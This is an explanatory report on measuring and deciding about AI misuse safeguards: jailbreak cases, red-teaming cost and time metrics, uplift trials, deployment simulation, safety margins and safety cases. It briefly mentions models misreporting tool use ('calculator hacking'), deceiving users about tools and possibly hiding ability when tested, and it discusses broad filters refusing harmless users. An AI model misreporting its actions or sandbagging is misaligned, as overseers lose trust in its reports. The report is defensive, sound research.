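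Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both versions for everyone. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

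Anthropic concluded that the bypass was minor. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during routine programming.

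The case shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model, and how blunt the withdrawal may be. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, many of them could have kept their access. The company and the government also had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since begun drafting one based on four questions:

1. How much more can the attacker do than with existing tools?
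2. How many kinds of attack does the jailbreak help with?
3. How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
4. How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question. A shared scale would help most if developers and governments agreed beforehand which scores justify a suspension. Otherwise, they could agree that a jailbreak is moderately serious and still disagree about what to do.

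### What legitimate users lose

Very few of a model's users are planning an attack, so most of the people a broad filter blocks are harmless. On a service that handles 100 million requests a day, a filter that blocks only 0.05% of them still blocks 50,000. Some harmless users are also affected more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers caused more noticeable problems for people with innocent questions about chemistry than the overall average suggested.

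It is also easier to keep refusals low when the filter covers only a narrow subject. Anthropic considered a narrow filter too risky for Fable 5 because of the model's capability in biology, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, and the company decided that people in other fields should not have to wait.

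Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model instead of refusing them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A student asking about cell division still gets an answer, but a researcher who needs the stronger model may gain little from the weaker one. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers over this rerouting. Their complaint had some merit, since Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery.

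In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. The company expected the change to benefit mainly patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecule design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

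Even a more precise classifier may not be able to tell a scientist from an attacker, because both can make the same request. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The classifier's only input is the conversation, so the developer needs other evidence about who is asking.

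Under ASL-3, Anthropic lifts some of its blocking for vetted organisations. It first checks that an organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's rules in the past. It continues to monitor use and can restore the filters if it suspects misuse. Anthropic now runs verification programmes for security teams and for life scientists. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and biology as available only to vetted organisations.

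Giving vetted users fewer filters is better than applying the same filters to everyone, but it favours established institutions. A university laboratory can easily prove what it does, while a self-employed security researcher or a new company may have little evidence to offer. Vetting also concentrates the remaining risk. A vetted user is less likely to be malicious, but one dishonest employee or stolen password could do more damage because the account has fewer filters. Monitoring therefore matters more for these accounts than for ordinary ones.

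### Models that anyone can download

Almost all of these measures work only if the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights faces no classifiers, account checks or vetting, and can train the model to stop refusing requests. Anthropic warns that it "may be difficult or impossible" for a model with public weights to pass the red-teaming that ASL-3 requires. It gives the same warning about letting untrusted users fine-tune a hosted model without moderation, although the developer can still withdraw a hosted service.

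Protection for a downloadable model therefore has to be in the model itself. Filtering the training data is the most durable option so far, though a determined attacker can supply the missing information. The Frontier Model Forum discusses two other options. Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge after training, but an attacker may be able to restore it by fine-tuning on a small dataset. A developer could also train a specialised model, for example one that is good at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. It is unclear how well this would work, and the developer would need a separate model for each field.

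If none of these reduces the risk enough, the developer's remaining option is to keep the weights private, at least at first. It could host the model for several months, study how people use it and then decide whether to publish the weights. But that evidence would be incomplete, because people can do things with an unguarded copy that they cannot do with a guarded model. Testing the model without safeguards is a better guide to the risk of publishing it.

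Publishing the weights also helps oversight because researchers can examine the model without asking permission. Under the Code, publication counts as one way to give outside evaluators access. But a developer can also give them access without publishing the weights.

After publishing a model's weights, the developer can still search forums and malware for signs of misuse, but it cannot see conversations or update the copies people have already made. Taking the file off its website or changing the licence will not stop a criminal who has the weights. A new jailbreak of Fable 5 led to a better classifier within weeks, whereas a new way of fine-tuning a published model would keep working on every existing copy. The developer therefore needs a larger safety margin before it publishes, to allow for attack techniques and tools that do not exist yet.

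## How the effectiveness of mitigations is measured

A developer can choose a sensible safety margin only if it knows how well its safeguards work. One number is rarely enough, because a safeguard can do well in one respect and badly in another. Effectiveness has five main parts:

| Part | What to measure | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Share of harmful requests that get a useful answer | 1 in 200 |
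| Effort | Time, skill or money that an attacker needs | Seven hours of an expert's work |
| Coverage | Harms, languages and products for which the safeguard works | Biological weapons, but not cyberattacks |
| Durability | How long the safeguard lasts as attackers learn and the model changes | Six weeks until the next jailbreak |
| Cost to legitimate users | Share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks | 1 in 2,000 |

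A filter can't be judged by its failure rate alone, since one that blocked every request would have a failure rate of zero but be useless. The prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused almost half of ordinary traffic. The importance of each measure also depends on the attacker. The failure rate matters most for people who ask once and give up, while the effort needed to get past the filter matters more for someone prepared to spend a month trying.

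### Automated tests

In the simplest test, the developer sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests, and another model counts how many get a helpful answer. The developer can repeat the test overnight after every change, so it is useful for comparing versions and noticing when an update has weakened a safeguard.

Some tests measure more than refusals. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for risks to national security and public safety, measures both how well safeguards prevent harmful answers and how well they preserve helpful ones. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a "Resilience Gap", which measures how much worse a model performs when it faces jailbreaks.

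A high refusal rate on a fixed test is weak evidence that a model will withstand a determined attacker. If a model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, the result covers only those 1,000 wordings, and an attacker can try others until one works. Training the model on requests similar to those in the test may also raise the score without making the model safer.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information with about the same accuracy as similar models without safeguards. A model can therefore refuse 99% of plainly worded requests and still give accurate forbidden information to someone who uses a jailbreak.

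Automated tests can also exaggerate the danger. The grader may count an answer as a failure because the model cooperated, even if the information was wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

Testers can also automate the search for new attacks. In February 2026, AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can use such techniques to find weaknesses before release, but attackers can also automate their search.

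### What 3,000 trials without a failure prove

Suppose a tester makes 3,000 attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. The safeguard's true failure rate could still be above zero, because the tester may have been unlucky. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The tester can set this equal to 5% to find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

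(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If 3,000 attempts to bypass a mitigation all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the mitigation's failure rate is below about 0.1%. When no attempt succeeds, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts. A single success in 3,000 attempts would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about 3 million attempts without a success.

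Even at a rate of 0.1%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A tester might produce 3,000 prompts by rewording each of 30 basic ideas 100 times. If the versions of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides little more information than 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to almost 10%.

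The bound describes the average result of attempts like those in the test, so it does not hold for a real attacker who studies each refusal and changes the next attempt accordingly. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 possible approaches defeats the safeguard completely. A random sample of 3,000 approaches would have a 74% chance of missing all of them, and the tester would then correctly report an average failure rate below 0.1%. But an attacker who used the model's responses to work towards a successful approach might find one quickly, after which nearly all of that attacker's requests would succeed.

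It would be better to count each attacker's whole campaign as one trial. The tester could give a skilled person a month and a budget, and record whether that person ever got through. The same formula would then apply if the attackers worked independently and resembled real ones. However, reaching the 0.1% limit would take 3,000 failed campaigns, which no developer is likely to pay for. In practice, testers run a few campaigns and measure how much effort they take.

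### Expert red-teaming

Expert red-teamers can adapt, unlike a fixed test. AISI records how long its experts need to develop a universal jailbreak. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher gave figures for different kinds of misuse of a single model.

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, both attacked for help with biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
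| One model, attacked for help with different harms | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |

In the first comparison, the experts used a publicly known weakness to defeat the easier system but had to develop a new jailbreak for the harder one. The roughly 40-fold difference shows that developers can make attacks much more difficult.

The second comparison shows why coverage matters, because a developer could truthfully advertise that its model takes experts five hours to break, although the safeguards against most kinds of misuse took only minutes to break. Coverage can have gaps even within one category. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Models with downloadable weights were also quick to break.

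AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort developers put into them. A more capable model is not necessarily harder to attack. In data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. A capable model may even be easier to misuse if it can process a language that the weaker model monitoring it can't.

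Measuring effort by working time leaves out computing costs and makes the result depend on the expert's skill. The research organisation FAR.AI instead estimates what a reliable jailbreak would cost. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tried to jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, and Grok for $24 in its weakest area.

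These amounts are easier to compare with an attacker's resources than a refusal rate is. A cost of $24 would deter hardly anyone. A cost of $14,000 would probably stop most curious teenagers, but not a well-funded criminal group.

If an expert breaks a safeguard in seven hours, the developer knows that someone with similar skill needs no more than about seven hours. A failed attempt shows only that this expert's methods did not work in the time available. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but a novice may be able to use a jailbreak that someone else has shared. If 100 people use a jailbreak that took seven hours to create, that is about four minutes of work per person. The time spent creating it then matters less than how quickly the developer finds and blocks it.

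Red-teamers also need to test safeguards separately and together. The Frontier Model Forum explains that separate tests make it easier to find the weak component, while combined tests can reveal problems between components that each work alone. Combined tests should include the developer's response to attacks. If a developer exempts its red-teamers from account bans, for example, the results may understate how hard an attack would be for an ordinary user.

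### Bug bounties

A bug bounty lets many more people look for ways around a safeguard. They may try approaches that a small red team would never consider, and the programme can continue after release, when new attacks appear. This makes it a good way to discover that a safeguard has failed and to learn how long safeguards tend to last.

A bug bounty is a poor way to estimate a safeguard's failure rate. A developer that receives two reports in a year usually doesn't know how many people tried to break the safeguard, how skilled they were, or how many hours they spent. A year without reports could mean that the safeguard is strong, that the reward was too small, or that someone found a jailbreak and sold it elsewhere.

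The developer also doesn't hear from people who are afraid to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. If they are right, the number of reports depends partly on how well the reporting system works.

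### Trials with people

Red-teaming shows whether someone can get forbidden answers, but not whether those answers would help them do anything. Researchers can study this with an uplift trial, which compares how well people complete a task with and without an AI model.

In one such study, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who used only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, that would mean a success rate of about 54% in the group using models. Writing a feasible plan is easier than carrying it out, so the result does not show how many participants could have produced a virus.

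The study measured how much AI models help, but researchers need another group of participants to measure how much safeguards reduce that help. They could randomly assign participants to use the internet alone, the internet and a guarded model, or the internet and the same model without safeguards. Suppose the success rates on a harmless substitute task were 10%, 13% and 40%, respectively. The unguarded model would have added 30 percentage points and the guarded one 3, so the safeguards would have removed 90% of the help.

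With 100 people in each group, however, the 95% confidence interval for the guarded model's effect would run from about −6 to +12 points. The trial would have shown that the safeguards help, but it would not have ruled out that the guarded model still gave substantial assistance.

Safeguards will also look better than they are if the novice volunteers accept a refusal and move on. Researchers can deal with this by having experts find the best available jailbreak and give it to the volunteers. The trial would then measure how much the model still helps after a successful attack, taking into account any loss of ability that the jailbreak causes. Such trials are expensive and slow, so a developer can't repeat them after every update.

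### Comparing the guarded model with the fully elicited one

The EU Code requires a similar comparison. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must compare the risks with its safety and security mitigations in place and the risks when testers have fully elicited the model. This separates two reasons why a model may appear safe. Take two models that testers try to use for the same dangerous task:

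| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate when fully elicited | 5% | 60% |
| Success rate with mitigations | 4% | 4% |

Model A is safe mainly because it is not very good at the task, whereas Model B is safe only while its safeguards work. The second row alone, where the models look equally safe, does not show this difference. A new jailbreak could be disastrous for Model B but would hardly affect Model A. Samwald and colleagues therefore require developers to test mitigations more thoroughly the more their decision relies on them, and to consider how likely the mitigations are to become less effective.

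To elicit a model's full capabilities, testers may have to give it more computing power, better tools and carefully written instructions, or train it further. Under the Code, they must at least match what the relevant attackers could do. They must also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of ability. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

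The effort put into drawing out a model's abilities can change the test result considerably. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Without such work, a developer would underestimate both the model's inherent risk and how much its safeguards have to achieve. Even then, a model may hide some of its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

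The comparison in the Code concerns risks, not just test scores. A drop in the attack success rate from 60% to 4% does not mean that the risk has fallen by the same proportion, because the attackers who still succeed may be the most dangerous.

### Predicting misbehaviour in ordinary use

A model can also misbehave when nobody is attacking it. To estimate how often, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method at OpenAI that replays old conversations with a new model:

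1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and to look for new ones.
4. Use the share of bad replies as a forecast.
5. Repeat the measurement on real conversations after release to see whether the forecast was right.

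OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a study of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. OpenAI reports that its forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

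Some forecasts were much worse. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate measured after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and OpenAI expects to reduce these differences.

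For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better in 8.

For changes of that size, the simulation also predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past. Developers most need warning of these large changes, but they learn which categories have changed only after release, so they cannot know in advance when to trust the simulation over the simpler assumption.

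Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts used a method they had revised after the model's release. The result is therefore good evidence that the method works, but OpenAI could not have used these exact forecasts in its release decision.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 99% or more for traditional tests. The researchers also simulated coding agents, using another model to imitate the tools. When that model had enough background information, an AI judge did no better than chance at telling the simulated work from the real work.

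The method cannot detect very rare failures, and OpenAI puts its limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The method also keeps the user's earlier messages fixed and generates a single reply, so it does not show how an attacker would respond to the new model's refusals. OpenAI presents it as a supplement to red-teaming.

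The greatest strength of this forecasting method is that outsiders can later compare a developer's published forecast with what happened. They can also make rough forecasts themselves using public data. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, and 1.75 when they used recent private data.

A record of past errors also helps a developer choose its safety margin. The Code suggests that developers consider how accurate similar assessments have been when setting this margin. If the forecast is 2 cases in 100,000 and the worst past error was 21-fold, a cautious developer would check that 42 in 100,000 was still acceptable.

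### Where the evidence is mostly opinion

Some mitigations are almost impossible to test in these ways. Red teaming, for example, cannot measure how many disasters whistleblower protection will prevent. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues instead asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, including attacks with weapons of mass destruction and disruption of critical sectors.

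| Measure | Experts who agreed, depending on the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

These percentages record opinions, not measured effects. Even if 84% of experts think that filters would reduce a risk, the filters might reduce it by only a tenth. The survey also asked respondents to assume that the law required the measures, companies carried them out well and competent regulators supervised them, but real companies may do much worse. Only about 8% of the respondents worked in industry, so few of them had direct experience of running these safeguards.

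The results are still useful for deciding what to try and what to study. The experts' favourite measures mostly help people discover dangers and weak safeguards, and do little to stop an attack directly. For instance, an audit reduces risk only if somebody acts on its findings. Uuk and colleagues call for empirical evidence on how well the measures work.

### The UK institute's principles

A developer with results from several of these methods still needs to decide whether they are good enough. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for safeguards against misuse:

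1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful answers, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and others maintain this protection over time.
3. Gather evidence, for example from red-teaming, fixed tests and automated attacks. Third parties should produce some of it or review what the developer has produced.
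4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks may appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together show that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. Share the reasoning with outsiders for criticism, and ideally publish a version with sensitive details removed.

The first step is especially valuable because a developer that starts with the requirement that a novice working alone must not get help making a known pathogen cannot easily present a high score on a general refusal test as success. From this requirement, the tester also knows whom to imitate and which harms to cover. The fourth step deals with whether mitigations keep working over time, which one round of testing before release can't establish.

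The steps focus on preventing misuse, so a developer also has to measure how many legitimate requests its safeguards block. The steps also leave the developer to decide how strong the safeguards must be. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, compare them between models or decide how much to strengthen them as models improve.

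Developers could make their requirements easier to check by including numbers. For example, a developer might promise that finding a universal jailbreak for biological, chemical or cyber attacks will cost at least $10,000. An outside tester could then try to prove the developer wrong. By FAR.AI's estimates from July 2026, two of the four models would have failed.

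## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

A developer that knows a jailbreak costs at least $10,000 still has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them and how much damage they could do. To decide whether the model is safe enough to release, it then compares the estimated risk with its limit, allowing for the chance that the estimate is wrong.

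### A simple calculation

Including severity in the earlier calculation for biological attacks gives a rough formula for the residual risk from misuse:

residual risk = attempts per year × added chance of success × share of help that gets past the safeguards × severity

The added chance of success is how much a model without safeguards would improve an attacker's odds. The example that follows uses invented numbers and concerns a model that can help novices make a biological weapon.

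| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 |
| Added chance of success without safeguards | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of help that gets past the safeguards | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths in a successful attack | 5,000 |

Without safeguards, the model would cause 100 expected deaths a year (20 × 1/1,000 × 5,000). With them, it would cause 0.1, equivalent to a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people. If the developer has set a limit of 0.5 expected deaths a year, the model passes.

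The formula assumes that an attacker who gets a tenth of the model's help gains a tenth of the added chance, which is rarely true of real projects. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic reports that making such weapons often involves one or more bottleneck steps. One answer about a bottleneck could help an attacker more than a hundred other answers, and without it the others may provide almost no help.

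The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts. If there were 200 a year instead of 20, the model would cause 1 expected death a year, twice the limit.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose the share of 1 in 1,000 comes from three layers of protection. Tested separately, refusal training lets through 20% of harmful requests, classifiers let through 5% and account checks let through 10%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule for combining such figures, which is to multiply them:

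0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001

The rule holds only if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI, like nuclear power, needs several layers of safety because no single technique is reliable enough. But it also examines whether different techniques might fail for the same reasons.

There is some evidence that different AI models tend to fail in the same cases. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), twelve models wrote programs to solve 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. A majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The experiment concerned software, not weapons, but refusal training and classifiers both depend on language models, so a prompt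 that gets past one may well get past the other.

The table recalculates the example for different degrees of overlap.

| How the layers fail | Share of help that gets past | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 50 attackers has a method that defeats all three layers, and the layers otherwise fail independently | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| Everything that gets past the classifiers also gets past the other two layers | 5% | 5 |

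Only the first result is within the limit of 0.5. In the second case, one attacker in 50 accounts for almost all of the risk. Testing each layer separately would barely reveal the problem, because the layers' failure rates would rise only to about 22%, 7% and 12%.

A developer can reduce the overlap by choosing layers that work in different ways. Clever wording that fools one language model might also fool a second one that learned from the same list of forbidden topics, but it won't get anyone through an identity check. The developer should not assume it can multiply the layers' failure rates until it has tested the layers together.

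### The safety margin

A safety margin is the gap between the estimated risk and the limit. In the example with independent failures, the estimate is a fifth of the limit, so the true risk could be up to five times the estimate without exceeding the limit. Under Measure 4.1 of the EU Code, the margin has to allow for later changes in the model, a faulty assessment, and mitigations that fail.

Suppose the developer thinks that new tools could double the help the model gives, that its tests could have understated this help by half, and that the safeguards could let through three times as much as in testing. If all three were true, the risk would be 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 times the estimate, or 1.2 expected deaths a year, so a margin of five would be too small. To allow for all three, the developer would have to reduce the estimated risk to about 0.04 expected deaths a year, for instance by improving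 the safeguards or limiting who can use the model.

Assuming that everything goes wrong at once is less excessive than it may seem, because the errors can have a common cause. For example, if testers did not work hard enough, they may have both underestimated the model's abilities and overestimated its safeguards.

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't specify how large it should be or how to set it. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often fail to include one.

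### Google's alert thresholds

When the limit is a capability tier, the safety margin is the gap between the model's capabilities and that tier, which Google calls a safety buffer. Google's testers run "early warning evaluations" that show how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. Google also sets an alert threshold below that level, so it gets a warning if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment.

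The buffer therefore has to cover the progress that models could make between assessments, plus an allowance for error in the test:

buffer = progress per month × months between assessments + allowance for error

Suppose a test has a maximum score of 100 and experts judge that a model reaches the critical level at 80. The numbers are again invented.

| Progress per month | Months between assessments | Allowance for error | Buffer | Alert threshold |
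|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 3 | 5 points | 17 points | 63 |
| 8 points | 3 | 5 points | 29 points | 51 |
| 8 points | 1.5 | 5 points | 17 points | 63 |

If the rate of progress doubles, Google's framework allows the company to lower the alert threshold or test twice as often. The developer may also want time to build safeguards. If this takes two months and progress is 4 points a month, the buffer has to grow by another 8 points, unless the developer is willing to hold back the model until the safeguards are ready.

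When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google and any experts it consults examine how close the model is to the critical level and what risk it poses. They then draw up a response plan, which usually includes mitigations. If they find that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead.

Moving the threshold can be sensible. A model might score highly on a biology quiz without being able to help in a laboratory, and every new model would then trigger a warning under the old threshold. But a company that wants to release a model could also move the threshold to dismiss an inconvenient warning. Outsiders could tell the difference only if Google published its reasons.

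Google's framework doesn't specify the buffer's size or a fixed interval between assessments. It requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, Google first checks whether the model has gained important new abilities. The buffer therefore has to cover the largest jump in ability that could happen between full assessments, which is hard to predict from an average monthly rate.

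### When a developer can't tell whether a model has reached a tier

Tests may not show clearly whether a model near a threshold has crossed it, a problem Anthropic faced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, despite its improvement on some related tasks. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7, including on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

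Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, so it applied them without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. It did not apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Sonnet 4, because it found that this model had made smaller gains and was not near the threshold.

Anthropic said it also acted early so that it could develop and refine the protections before it needed them. It kept the option of removing them if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold. The company described its decision as going beyond what it knew to be necessary. But its policy treated a model as over the threshold by default, so it arguably had no choice.

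OpenAI follows a similar practice. It treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, as it had ChatGPT agent, although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI likewise says it is "treating" all three versions of the model as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains why a test may not settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. Some tests are good at ruling one out, because a model that fails an easy version of a task will probably fail the hard version, but a model that passes the easy version may still fail the hard one. OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

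The earlier example shows why precaution makes sense. Without safeguards, the model would cause 100 expected deaths a year if it is above the tier, and we assume it adds no risk if it is below. The developer could leave out the safeguards and stay within the limit of 0.5 only if the chance that the model was above the tier was less than 0.5%, so being 90% sure that it is below isn't nearly enough.

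Safeguards applied as a precaution block legitimate requests even when the model turns out to be harmless. Precaution can also let a developer indefinitely postpone deciding whether the model has reached the tier, which matters if other promises take effect only once it has. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept an earlier promise because it was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model only as a precaution. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by meeting all of the tier's requirements and keeping those promises until it has shown that the model is below the tier.

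Further testing can also settle the matter, as it did within four weeks when OpenAI was unsure about Astra.

### A safety case, step by step

After deciding that a model needs stronger safeguards, a developer still needs to establish that those safeguards are enough. It can do this by writing a safety case, a kind of structured argument that the UK nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to help an attacker (an inability case), or accept that it is capable enough and argue that the mitigations prevent the harm (a control case).

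Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for a hypothetical AI assistant. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. It converts the qualitative risk level in its framework into a number, T, such as a maximum number of expected deaths per year.
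2. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know.
3. Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each of them fulfils and how long it takes.
4. The developer adds time for account bans. The red-teamers keep their accounts so that they can continue working, while another team finds out how long it takes to get a new account after a ban.
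5. A mathematical model converts these times into an estimate of the added risk.
6. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below T. It continues testing after release and, if the risk is heading above T, strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

The fifth step improves on the simple calculation above, which assumes that safeguards block a fixed share of the model's help. Clymer and colleagues assume that a persistent attacker gets the answers eventually, and that safeguards reduce the risk by making this take longer. The added risk is

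U = a × D × ∫ [p_guarded(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The two p terms are the chances of success after time t with the guarded assistant and with no assistant. (The paper prints the curve for the unguarded assistant in place of p_none, apparently by mistake.)

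The developer finds p_guarded by shifting the success curve for the unguarded assistant later by the time attackers spend getting past the safeguards. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant would get all the necessary answers in 10 weeks and then have a 2% chance of success. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 weeks, the novice reaches the same 2% chance only after 30 weeks. If 40% of attackers would persist for 10 weeks but only 5% for 30, the safeguards reduce the number who reach that 2% chance by a factor of eight.

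The developer also has to check that responding within one month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly defeating the safeguards while many attacks were in progress. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed T, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. The choice of one month is arbitrary, and a month would be far too long if a jailbreak allowed someone to cause a disaster within days.

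The written argument then has three main claims, which together support the conclusion that the assistant does not raise the risk above T:

- The only way the assistant could raise the risk that far is by helping novices along the route to harm that the developer studied.
- Along that route, the risk stays below T as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its policies. This claim relies on the tests overstating the risk if they are wrong at all, and on the developer responding within a month.
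- The safeguards will remain in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

This layout makes it easier to find the weakest point, which is probably the first claim. That claim rests on experts' assessment of the capability tests, and a trained team or a second route to harm would make it false. Much of the other evidence is also expert judgement. The researchers call their mathematical model a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose assumptions that overstate the risk. If the assumptions overstate it too much, the model may produce so many false alarms that people stop taking it seriously.

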